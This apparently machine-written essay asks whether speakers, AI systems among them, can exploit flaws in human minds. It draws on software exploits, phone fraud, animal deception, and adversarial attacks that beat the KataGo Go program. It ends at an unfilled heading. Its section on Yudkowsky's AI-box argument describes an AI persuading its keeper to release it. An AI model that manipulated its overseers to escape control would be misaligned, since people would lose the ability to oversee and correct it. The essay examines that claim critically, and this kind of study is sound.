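# Can a Persuasive Speaker Exploit the Human Mind?

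## The question and where it came from

Some writers on computer security and artificial intelligence argue that the human mind has vulnerabilities, as software does, and that a clever enough speaker could exploit them to make a person act against their own goals. The speaker may be a fraudster, a recruiter, a propagandist or an AI system. Others reply that people are hard to talk into anything that really hurts them, and that the comparison with software is misleading.

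From the middle of 2024, attackers broke into Samsung Galaxy phones with doctored image files, which they seem to have sent over WhatsApp. Unit 42, the research unit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that each file had a compressed archive added to its end. When Samsung's image-decoding component processed the file, a flaw in the component let spyware in the archive unpack and run. The spyware could then record through the microphone and copy photos, contacts and call logs. Unit 42 thinks the attack may have worked without the owner tapping anything, but it has not shown this.

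In the other event, a phone caller claims to work for a bank or a government agency and warns that somebody else is using the listener's account. The listener moves their savings to where the caller says the money will be safe, and loses it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects reports of such calls, and its *False alarm, real scam* (2025) notes that some people aged sixty or over emptied their bank accounts.

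In both cases, an attacker prepares an input, the target processes it in the usual way, and the attacker gains at the target's expense. But nothing in the phone weighed up whether to run the spyware, whereas the person with the savings did weigh up what to do, and had a reason to act because they believed they were rescuing their money. They could have asked an awkward question or hung up, as many people presumably do. That difference may be deep, or having reasons may just give an attacker something else to exploit.

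### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is a mistake in a program. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) says that modern applications generally have hundreds if not thousands of bugs, most of which never cause trouble. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can deliberately trigger to create a condition they can exploit. Schneier illustrates the difference with tax law, which resembles a program because it takes a year's finances as input and produces a sum owed. A drafting error in the US tax act of 2017 classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families got surprise bills of $10,000 or more. This was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to cut their own taxes. Technology companies did exploit a vulnerability with the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", an arrangement of Irish and Dutch subsidiaries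 through which they moved profits to tax havens.

An exploit is a technique for using a vulnerability. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* distinguishes the flaw, the technique and the attack. In the Samsung case, the flaw was in the image decoder and the doctored file was the exploit. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, covers attacks that use a previously unknown vulnerability. These attacks matter because nobody can repair a flaw, or watch for its use, without knowing it exists. Doctored files were in circulation by July 2024. Samsung received a private report of the flaw that September and issued a fix in April 2025. Until then, even a careful owner with a fully updated phone was exposed. The update fixed the flaw on every phone that installed it, but no company can issue an update for people.

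Schneier counts the brain among the systems that people can hack, because it relies on mental shortcuts that suited a way of life very different from ours. However, he defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and a brain has no designer. The obvious substitute for the designers' intentions is the person's own goals. An exploit is then, roughly, a way of convincing someone that a harmful act serves those goals.

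Computer scientists noticed early that some attacks on computer systems work by influencing the user. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) distinguishes autonomous attacks, which operate entirely inside machines and networks, from cognitive attacks, which succeed only if a person changes their behaviour. In one of its examples, a 23-year-old posted a false press release announcing that the company Emulex would restate its earnings as losses, that its chief executive had resigned and that regulators were investigating. The share price dropped from $113 to $43 before trading stopped about an hour later. More than three million shares were traded at prices distorted by the hoax, and the price had nearly recovered by the end of the day.

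The investors who sold that morning reasoned sensibly from a false report, since learning that a company has misstated its profits is a good reason to sell. News services had passed the report on without checking it. If the case revealed a flaw, it was at least as much in the system people rely on for information as in their minds.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion, manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or not. A doctor who talks a patient into giving up smoking is persuading them. Deception means getting someone to believe what the speaker thinks is false. Coercion changes a person's options, usually through a threat, so a robbery victim who hands over a wallet may still understand the situation fully. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, but it is roughly influence that bypasses or misuses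 a person's reasoning, for instance by making them panic so that they do not stop to check.

A single phone call can involve all of these. The caller deceives the victim by posing as a bank official and manipulates them by rushing them. The call starts to become coercive when a supposed officer claims that the victim's Social Security number has turned up in a drug-smuggling case.

Zeller (2026), in *How to Outsmart an AI*, follows the psychologist Robert Cialdini and says that persuasion becomes manipulation when a speaker exploits people's vulnerabilities or leaves them less able to make an informed choice. This fits common usage well enough, but it defines manipulation partly in terms of exploitation, so it doesn't do much to explain what exploitation is. Cybenko and colleagues also had trouble with this distinction. They counted false postings meant to move a share price as cognitive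 hacking but excluded advertising, and they conceded that the line between the two is difficult to draw.

### Beliefs, goals and expected value

Much of the argument uses ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. In this theory, a person has beliefs, held to degrees that can be written as probabilities, and goals, which determine how good or bad each outcome would be. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

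Take a retired woman with $100,000 in the bank, whose goal is to keep it. A caller tells her that a thief is about to drain the account and that she must move the money to a safe one. Suppose that if the story is true, money she leaves is lost and money she moves is safe, and that if the story is false it is the other way round. Let p be the probability she gives to the story. Then:

- Moving the money has an expected value of p × $100,000.
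- Leaving it has an expected value of (1 − p) × $100,000.

Moving is the better choice when p is greater than one half. At p = 0.9, the comparison is $90,000 against $10,000. Her goal has not changed and her arithmetic is correct, but the caller has led her to use the wrong value for p.

The example leaves out the option that would save her, which is to hang up and ring the bank. This takes a few minutes and protects the money whether or not the caller's story is true, unless a real thief is very quick. So the fraudster has to insist that the thief will take the money within minutes. The FTC says these callers build up fear and urgency, and keep people on the line so that a calmer friend or relative can't see through the story.

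A speaker might also try to change something deeper, the woman's goal, so that she no longer cared about keeping her savings. People who talk about "taking over" a mind tend to switch between meaning a change in beliefs and a change in goals, and the best-known claim of this kind has the same ambiguity.

### "Humans are not secure"

That claim dates from 2002 and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. He was arguing against a safety proposal to build an advanced AI in sealed hardware, let it communicate only with its programmers, and keep it there until they are convinced it is safe. He wrote the argument as a dialogue in which one character proposes the box and the other answers that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks both faster and better than a person, would just convince its keeper to let it out. The second character says that security on the box makes no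 difference because "Humans are not secure," and that such an AI could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

The defender of the box objects that a person can always say no, and cannot imagine any words that would change that. The reply, which is the key point in the dialogue, is that the AI would make its keeper want to let it out. It denies that a firm resolution is a defence, because a resolution is itself a state of mind, and states of mind are what the speaker sets out to change.

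Failing to imagine a convincing message is weak evidence that none exists. Samsung's engineers presumably could not have described a picture that would take over the phone before somebody reported the flaw in their image decoder. But we know that flaw was real because somebody found it and used it. Being unable to rule out an irresistible paragraph does not show that one exists, so the comparison gives Yudkowsky no further support. He ran role-played games in 2002 to support the claim, but he withheld the transcripts and himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

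The claim also concerns a superhuman speaker, so it could be true even if ordinary con artists are fairly limited. The success of con artists does not establish the claim, because someone lied to about their bank account has not lost control of their mind.

### The spread of "cognitive security"

People in computer security were starting to use similar language at the time. *Cognitive Hacking: A Battle for the Mind* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2002) appeared in the magazine *IEEE Computer*. In 2017 Rand Waltzman, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee that traditional cybersecurity defends the infrastructure that carries information but does little against mass manipulation. He called the missing defence "cognitive security".

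Waltzman's testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-426* explains the difference with an example. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a server with empty messages until it fails. In December 2011, opponents of the Russian government were using a Twitter hashtag to organise a demonstration, and government supporters flooded the hashtag with automated junk at ten messages a second. This overloaded the people trying to find their instructions, and by his account it wrecked the operation.

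Waltzman also defined a cognitive vulnerability as a premise that an audience is predisposed to accept because it appeals to existing fears or anxieties. By that definition, nearly everyone has vulnerabilities. This is a much more modest idea than taking over someone's mind through a terminal.

The term "cognitive security" spread before people agreed on what it meant. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review, found mainly military uses, but some researchers used the term for the application of cognitive processes to cybersecurity, and others for self-learning AI systems. The review cites a broad definition by Ask and colleagues, who describe cognitive security as a state of having "trusted boundaries" that protect cognitive assets from unauthorized influence or access. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative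 Modeling Framework* (2026) proposes a measurable definition, the degree to which people draw on true and constructive information, over other information, to reach judgments aligned with the truth. The two definitions can conflict. If a man's family talks him out of a quack cure after he has told them to stay out of it, they violate his cognitive security under the first definition, because their influence is unauthorized, but improve it under the second, because they help him reach a better judgment.

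By 2026 AI researchers had also adopted the term "cognitive security". *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* (2026) asks developers to prioritize protecting human cognitive processes from "hazardous influence". A post by jsteinhardt, in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, refers instead to people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions, and lists AI persuasion, loss of touch with reality, convincing false information and blackmail among the threats. But blackmail is coercion, and it would work even on a mind with no flaws. People have also never had full control over their beliefs, which come largely from parents, friends and newspapers.

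Meanwhile, the comparison with computers has grown more elaborate. Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, recommended a scheme by K. Melton that divides cognition into five layers, from a "sensory interface" to a "cultural substrate". Melton places most cognitive exploits in a layer called the NeuroCompiler, which interprets the world quickly and automatically before conscious thought begins. Some of Schneier's readers were less impressed, and one warned that comparisons between brains and computers tend to confuse more than they clarify. Melton says the NeuroCompiler is a new name for what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. Renaming it adds no evidence about how far a speaker can influence it.

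The claims are larger in security policy. Al-Rodhan (2026), in *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground*, presents psychological warfare as today's primary battleground. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, more practically suggests a shared registry of known manipulation techniques, modeled on the databases that list software vulnerabilities. He grants that it is much less clear with people than with software what counts as exploitation and what counts as legitimate persuasion, and that the victims are often the last to notice.

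*Rethinking Cognitive Security*, an advocacy blog, takes this last point further. It argues that victims may go on thinking their reasoning is intact because the attack has compromised the faculties they would need to notice it. That may sometimes happen, but the claim is hard to test. A person's report that nothing is wrong no longer counts as evidence against it, and people who have changed their minds for good reasons will report the same thing.

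Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether the holes are anything more than the fears and habits that everybody has and a speaker can exploit. The second, among people who accept that the holes exist, is whether the harm stops at a bad purchase or a lost pension or extends to the open-ended control that Yudkowsky described. The third is whether anyone can close them, given that people need to be open to what others tell them and fraudsters depend on the same openness.

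## The argument that evolved minds have more vulnerabilities than designed systems

People who think the human mind has many vulnerabilities often point to its origins. Engineers plan, test and repair software, but nobody planned the brain, so on this view it probably has more vulnerabilities than software does, and worse ones.

In a 2026 newspaper article, Ginis and Klein compared the human brain to software. Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos, an AI model it had not yet released, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Ginis and Klein call the brain "another complex system full of vulnerabilities". Mythos gained its skill through general improvements in coding and reasoning, not specific training for security work, and they expect AI to become skilled at influencing people the same way. They compare today's advertisers and fraudsters to a thief who cracks a password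 by trying every combination, but they think future systems will predict which message works on whom, and why.

jsteinhardt argues from recent cases. Scammers used live faked video to pose as the finance chief and other staff of the engineering firm Arup, and an employee wired them $25.6 million in 15 transactions. There are also many reports of people developing delusions after long conversations with chatbots, including people with no history of mental illness. Many of those affected so far were children, elderly or already unwell, but jsteinhardt expects better AI systems to reach more and more people, and in the worst case everyone. This forecast depends on the speaker improving. It would be just as worrying if an engineer had designed the brain.

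Other writers on AI risk supply the evolutionary part. They describe the brain as a kludge, a clumsy patchwork that happens to work, and they expect any naturally evolved mind, even an alien one, to have flaws that somebody with enough data could find. Put together, the argument has six premises:

1. Complex systems contain flaws that nobody has noticed.
2. Natural selection keeps whatever works well enough, and nobody checks the result for flaws.
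3. The brain now meets inputs that selection did not prepare it for.
4. Nobody can send out a repair for brains, as a company can for software.
5. People share an architecture, so a flaw found in one person may serve against many.
6. A capable enough searcher can find such flaws.

The conclusion is that human minds are more vulnerable than designed systems, and that a clever enough speaker will be able to exploit them.

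The premise about complexity is hardly in doubt, but it applies to designed systems as well as evolved minds. All 10,000 flaws that Mythos found were in software that people had designed. If the brain is more vulnerable than that software, one of the other premises has to explain why.

### Tinkering and good-enough rules

In his 1977 essay *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something useful out of whatever is available. An engineer, by contrast, works to a plan with materials and tools chosen for the job. Selection can only modify bodies that already exist, and each modified version has to survive. One result is a nerve that runs from the brain to the voice box through the chest, looping under a large artery. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. Jacob thought that the human brain had evolved in a similar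 way, with a newer cortex added to older structures that it only partly controls, and he compared this to adding a jet engine to an old horse cart.

This is better evidence that the brain is untidy than that it's insecure, because a roundabout design can still be reliable. The giraffe's nerve, for example, works. Programmers tinker too, and large programs contain a lot of old code that nobody fully understands or dares to delete.

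A better reason to expect exploitable flaws is that selection often favored speed over accuracy. Pievani, in *Flat Earthers on a Cruise*, points out that quick, rough judgments about food and threats kept our ancestors alive. He thinks manipulators exploit these quick responses, especially when people are tired or overloaded. His examples from shopping are mild. Food sells better when the label gives its lean share instead of its fat share, even when both describe the same product, and $9.99 feels cheaper than $10. He also says that reacting instinctively is often the most rational choice. A shortcut that saves time on a thousand ordinary purchases may be worth keeping even though a shopkeeper sometimes profits from it.

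### Inputs from outside the normal range

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found evidence that evolved responses can fail when animals meet new stimuli. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Tinbergen and his colleagues found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. He also described an oystercatcher, a wading bird, that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Biologists call the rod and the giant egg supernormal stimuli, meaning artificial stimuli that trigger a response more strongly than natural ones do.

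A gull chick only needs a rule that distinguishes its parent's bill from the other things near the nest, and "peck at something long, thin and red, with strong contrast" is enough. Striped rods never appeared in the nest, so chicks that would have preferred them left just as many descendants as chicks that wouldn't. The rule worked for everything the chicks' ancestors met, but it fails for a striped rod, which is just outside that range.

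People probably have responses like this, and very sweet food is the usual example. But a persuasive speaker is not a new kind of input, since people have presumably lied to each other, flattered each other and invented emergencies for as long as they have had language. The Arup fraudsters used a new tool, faked video, to commit the old fraud of posing as the boss and asking for money. New technology can remove a check that people used to rely on, such as recognising a colleague's face. That is a real danger, but it is different from finding an equivalent of the striped rod for human judgment, which nobody has yet done.

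Some animals do produce the equivalent of the rod. In sensory exploitation, a signaller evolves a signal that exploits a sense or preference the receiver already has for another purpose. Females of the water mite *Neumania papillator* hunt by detecting the vibrations of small crustaceans. A courting male trembles his legs at a similar frequency, and the female often grabs him as if he were prey, which gives him a chance to mate. This may do her very little harm.

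Other deceptions kill the receiver. Male fireflies find a mate by flashing and waiting for the right reply. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the replies of other species and eat the males that come to them. A male could avoid this by ignoring every reply, but then he would never mate. So selection can leave even a lethal vulnerability in place if removing it would reduce reproduction more than keeping it does. Human trust may be like this, since a person who believed nobody would be safe from fraud but would learn almost nothing.

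### Evolution under attack

The fireflies also show that evolved systems are tested for flaws, contrary to the claim that nothing ever checks them. Predators, parasites and cheats have attacked animals for as long as animals have existed, and the easiest victims have left fewer descendants. In this respect, evolved systems seem to have been tested more strictly than much software. Developers test software on the inputs they expect, and it may not face a determined attacker until after release.

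However, evolution tests defences in a limited way, and even a very long contest can produce a good defence against one trick while leaving a species very vulnerable to a related one. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and the warblers have evolved a habit of throwing out eggs that look wrong. In response, cuckoos have evolved eggs that look more like the warblers' own. Yet a warbler that rejects a slightly odd egg will go on feeding a cuckoo chick several times its own size, whose rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of warbler chicks.

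Selection also works only on what affects reproduction. If people have evolved checks on what others tell them, those checks came from contests over things like food, mates and allies. Losing a pension at seventy makes little difference to how many children someone has, and telephone fraud is far too recent for people to have evolved in response.

People can learn to resist a trick without waiting for natural selection, though. Someone who hears how the fake bank call works becomes harder to fool with it and can warn a neighbour the same afternoon. This protection is incomplete, because people forget warnings and some never hear them. But a listener can become suspicious halfway through a call, whereas the Samsung phones stayed vulnerable until they were updated.

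Ginis and Klein worry that human vulnerabilities will go unrepaired because human attention, unlike software, has no owner who will pay to protect it. They think those who profit from manipulation have little reason to stop, since victims also tend to miss it. This argument doesn't depend on how the brain evolved, and it is probably the strongest reason to expect human vulnerabilities to last longer than those in software. It is weaker for fraud, where banks and victims can count their losses.

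### How much people have in common

Phones of the same model can run identical copies of a program, so a malicious file that works on one will often work on the rest. Human brains share a general plan, but people differ in their genes, experiences and beliefs, and in whom they trust. In biology, such variation limits the damage one pathogen can do. Irish farmers in the 1840s relied heavily on a single variety of potato, the Lumper, and lost most of the crop when a blight arrived that could kill it.

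A flashing light is probably the closest known equivalent, for people, of a doctored image file. In 1997 a Japanese television station broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with a few seconds of rapid red and blue flashes, and hundreds of children went to hospital, some of them with seizures. The effect did not depend on reasoning, and willpower would not have prevented it. But the large majority of viewers were unharmed by the same flashes, because strong sensitivity to flashing light is rare.

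Some flaws are much more widely shared. Visual illusions work on most people, including people who know about them, but they don't make anybody hand over money. A message that does usually has to fit the person's circumstances, so fraudsters call large numbers of people and accept that most will hang up. The shared architecture of brains therefore makes it plausible that one message could have a small effect on nearly everyone or a large effect on a few. The argument requires a message with a large effect on nearly everyone, and it includes no example of one.

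### Software with a mathematical proof

The argument is stronger when it compares the brain with the best designed software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. It has roughly 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers wrote an exact mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and then proved, with a computer checking each step, that the code always meets it. Unlike testing, a proof can show that a program has no bugs of a given kind. According to the seL4 project, this proof rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and so overwrites adjacent memory.

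Any such proof depends on assumptions, which the developers list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. For the main proof they assume that:

- the hardware works as their model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
- the parts written in assembly language, about 340 lines on ARM processors, are correct;
- the code that starts the kernel, about 1,200 lines, has loaded it properly;
- no other device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.

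They also have a proof that the kernel does not leak secrets, but it does not cover timing channels, through which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. The hardware assumption can also fail in practice. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that it disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring cells and changes their contents, which a proof about the code cannot rule out.

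Even so, an auditor of seL4 has a short list of things to worry about, and nobody could write such a list for a brain. Nobody has a specification of correct human judgment to prove anything against. So some designed systems are more secure than any evolved mind, in a sense we can state exactly. But seL4 is tiny and very unusual. Most software has no such proof, and the Samsung image decoder is more typical. A proof would not have protected the retired woman's money either, because a banking program that carries out an instruction from the real account holder is working correctly.

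### Programs that nobody wrote line by line

Trained neural networks are neither evolved minds nor designed systems. Engineers write the training procedure, but the rules the finished network uses come from a huge number of small adjustments that preserve whatever improved the results. This process resembles natural selection more than programming, and it produces similar weaknesses.

The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned Go mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to beat KataGo by having it play against a copy that could not learn from its losses. The researchers could give the copy any position and see how it would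 respond, but they did not use its internal settings.

Their first attacker beat a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while it was behind. The researchers gave KataGo a simple rule against this, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They then looked for flaws in the repaired program and found a much more serious one. The new attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revises this only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won over 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions, which can take more than an hour a move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training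 the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

This attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that an amateur can stop the ring attack virtually every time. To capture the ring, the attacker needs a group of its own stones inside it. That group is weak, so the human captures it first. People can also use the attack. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

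A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested why KataGo had missed something so simple. A network can judge whether a group is safe by passing counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. This rough method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training did little to push the network towards a correct one, which is the same problem the gull chick has. The commenter also partly blamed KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small local patches. Tseng and colleagues tested that idea by training a strong Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and an adapted attacker still beat it. They think self-play is a likelier cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never come across the positions that would expose its mistake.

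Tseng's group also tested two kinds of defensive training. KataGo's developer had already used the first, adding ring positions to a small share of the program's practice games. For the second, the group ran nine rounds, each time training a new attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. Both methods worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced, but new attackers still beat it.

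| Program attacked | Attacker | Positions searched per move by the program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Same new ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more of this training | Another new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
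| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences generally made a successful attack take more computation to find, and the last attacker trained against the nine-round version nearly always failed once the program searched further ahead. But none of the defended programs reached the standard of an amateur who just looks at the inner group. One new attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions a move without using a ring. Instead, it got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

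These results count against the idea that minds are exploitable because they evolved. KataGo did not evolve, yet it fell into a trap that evolved minds easily avoid. Chatbots are trained networks too, and Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes the current ones as "far more gullible than people". The Go results do support one part of the argument, because they show that a highly capable system can have a gross flaw that nobody has noticed. As far as Wang and colleagues know, players had used and studied KataGo for years before anyone found the ring attack. People's general competence therefore doesn't prove that they lack such a flaw. The comparison with human players is also a little unfair, because the researchers optimised their attackers against KataGo, not people.

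### Searching for a flaw in a person

The search relied on a frozen copy of the target, which the attacker could play repeatedly, with a clear result after each game. No researcher could have run the same search on a person. A fraudster who says the wrong thing to a bank customer can't restore her to the state she was in before the call. She remembers the attempt and may tell the police.

Companies that test messages on millions of users can partly get around this problem. They can't reset one person and try again, but they can try a thousand versions of a message on similar people and keep the best. jsteinhardt's post gives an idea of the scale available to AI developers. At ten words each, 2.5 billion chat messages contain as many words as one person speaks in about 4,500 years. That much data should reveal a good deal about what works on average but less about a particular listener, and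 a flaw unique to her might never show up.

The Go attacker also did poorly against new targets without further training, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players who understood the idea behind the attack did much better and used it to beat several different programs. So a searcher who works out why a flaw exists may be able to exploit it widely, even where the exact sequence of moves does not carry over. Ginis and Klein expect AI systems to move from measuring which messages work to predicting why, and the Go results are a reason to take that forecast seriously. Experiments are needed to show how close anyone is to doing this with people.

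### More flaws, worse flaws and flaws that speech can reach

Writers who use this argument tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs separate support. The claim that sounds boldest is that evolved minds have more flaws than designed systems. Nobody knows how to count flaws in a brain, and it's not obvious what would qualify as one. The preference for $9.99 over $10 could be a flaw, or a minor side effect of reading prices quickly. Software vulnerabilities can at least be counted, and 10,000 in critical software is a large number. An evolved mind compares badly with seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, but perhaps not with the software on an ordinary phone.

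Evolved minds might instead have worse flaws. In one respect they do, because a fault in the brain's basic make-up can last a person's whole life, and selection may leave it there as long as it doesn't greatly reduce the number of offspring people have. In another respect, the worst software flaws look more serious. The phone ran the spyware in the Samsung file. A computer stores data and instructions in the same form, so an attacker who gets the machine to treat data as instructions can make it do almost anything. *Photuris* can lure the firefly to its death but cannot make it do anything else, and nothing in the six premises suggests that brains have a flaw equivalent to the computer's.

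The claim about speech matters most for persuasion, but it has the least support. Tinbergen's rod works by sight, the water mite's trembling by vibration and the cartoon by flashes of light. In each case a simple physical feature of the signal sets off the response. A caller on the telephone can't exploit a flaw in the visual system, and speech usually affects people through its meaning, which the listener can doubt, question or ignore.

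The argument makes it reasonable to expect flaws in human minds that nobody has catalogued, some lasting and some shared between people. It doesn't establish that human minds have more flaws than software, or that their flaws are worse overall. The brain's history alone is also not enough to show that a speaker could use these flaws to make people act against their own goals. That would require evidence about how people respond to speech.

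## The argument that people are hard to exploit by speech

The main argument that people are hard to exploit by speech is also evolutionary. If listening had regularly left people worse off, natural selection would have favoured those who ignored what they heard. Yet people depend on what others tell them for almost everything, from which mushrooms are poisonous to when the train leaves. Listening must therefore have benefited listeners overall, and it could hardly have done so unless they had some protection against liars.

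### Why anyone listens at all

The argument builds on two papers about animal signals by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. In 1978 they described a signal mainly as a way for one animal to manipulate another. In 1984 they gave more weight to the receiver, which evolves to see through signals that harm it. They expected signals between animals with conflicting interests to become loud and repetitive, like advertising, and signals between animals with shared interests to become quiet and take little effort.

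Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known defender of the view that people are hard to fool, concludes from this work that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If senders lose, they evolve to stop sending, and if receivers lose, they evolve to stop paying attention. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave an example of communication between predator and prey. Gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. Only a fit gazelle can jump like that, so the signal is hard to fake, and the dogs do well to believe it and chase another animal.

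In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) applied similar reasoning to human speech. A speaker wants to affect the listener in some way, and a lie will often do this as well as the truth. They claim that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for managing the risk of being deceived. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to walk into them, but they also watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and watch more closely when somebody seems aggressive or distracted.

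An example with invented numbers illustrates how much vigilance the argument requires. Suppose nine messages in ten are true, and each true message benefits a listener who believes it by 1 unit, while each lie harms a listener who believes it by 20. Someone who believes everything gains 0.9 units and loses 2 per message on average, so she would be better off not listening. Suppose a more careful listener rejects 80% of the lies and, by mistake, 10% of the truths. She gains 0.81 and loses 0.4, so listening leaves her 0.41 units better off per message.

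She still believes one lie in five. The argument gives good reason to think that people don't believe everything they are told, but it is consistent with plenty of successful fraud and, as with the male fireflies, with some listeners being ruined.

### What listeners check

Mercier calls the most basic check plausibility checking. A listener compares a claim with what they already believe, and a report of an elephant in the garden conflicts with most of what they know about elephants and gardens. Sperber and colleagues explain that this takes little effort because a listener already has to recall some related beliefs to understand a sentence, and notices contradictions with those beliefs in the process. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You also know that medical training takes years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job.

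Listeners can still accept a claim that fails this check if the speaker has a good argument. Mercier describes laboratory studies using short logic or maths puzzles that most people get wrong. Participants felt sure of their answers but changed their minds quite easily once somebody showed them why another answer was right. Sperber and colleagues think reasoning evolved largely so that speakers could convince wary listeners and listeners could tell good arguments from bad ones. This would explain why people mostly come up with reasons for what they already think.

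Listeners also judge the speaker's competence and interests. If a friend once repaired your computer, you have reason to listen to their advice about computers. But a speaker who knows the truth may have a reason to hide it. Mercier says he wouldn't believe even his own brother's advice to fold in a poker game. Sperber and colleagues report that three-year-olds already prefer informants who are well-meaning and have been right before. In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier adds that children can tell very strong arguments from very weak ones by the age of two and a half.

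Listeners' checks on speakers have known weak points. Sperber and colleagues concede that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even when they have had training and the liars are three years old. They also cite an experiment in which participants rated how trustworthy faces looked after seeing them for a tenth of a second. These ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, so people seem to form a view quickly and on very little evidence. The Noba textbook chapter *Persuasion* puts more weight on shortcuts like this, which it calls essential to survival but says leave people "vulnerable to exploitation".

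The fake bank call passes all of these checks. Bank fraud is common, the advice follows from the story, and a bank's security staff would know about it and want to protect the customer. But the caller has lied about who they are, and most of the listener's other judgments depend on the caller's identity.

### Stubbornness and distraction

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviewed the psychological evidence and concluded that people are not "strongly gullible", meaning ready to accept harmful messages out of undue deference. Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) goes further and argues that people more often err by being too stubborn. Many writers have thought the public is gullible, including ancient critics of democracy, who expected voters to follow the first demagogue who came along, and some Marxists, who thought workers had absorbed the ideas of the ruling class.

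One piece of evidence is that people in experiments tend to give advice too little weight. If they estimate the length of the Nile and then see somebody else's estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it on average, when halfway would make more sense if the other person is equally well informed. Mercier also notes that people who refuse vaccines or believe in a stolen election have nearly always heard the accurate account and rejected it. Rejecting the truth may be as harmful as accepting a falsehood, but it is harder for a stranger to direct someone who is stubborn.

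Security engineers distinguish between systems that fail open, like an electric lock that releases in a power cut, and systems that fail closed, like one that stays locked. Samsung's image decoder failed open when it processed the doctored files. Mercier in effect claims that human judgment fails closed. He says that when people are tired, distracted or unable to assess an argument, they mostly stop changing their minds.

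Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues suggested that people believe what they are told first and correct themselves afterwards. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But people can infer little from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Sperber and colleagues point to later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which the automatic belief disappeared when people had a reason to care if a statement was false, as with "Patrick is a good father".

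Distraction can still help a speaker with a weak case. In 1976 Petty, Wells and Brock had students listen to arguments about tuition fees while keeping track of marks that flashed on a screen. Distraction made strong arguments less persuasive, as Mercier would expect, but it made weak ones more persuasive, probably because students had less chance to spot their flaws. This fits the FTC's account of fraudsters who keep their victims frightened and on the phone. When people can't judge a message well, they seem to reject it by default if they can simply ignore it, but less reliably if they are already caught up in it.

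### Brainwashing, propaganda and advertising

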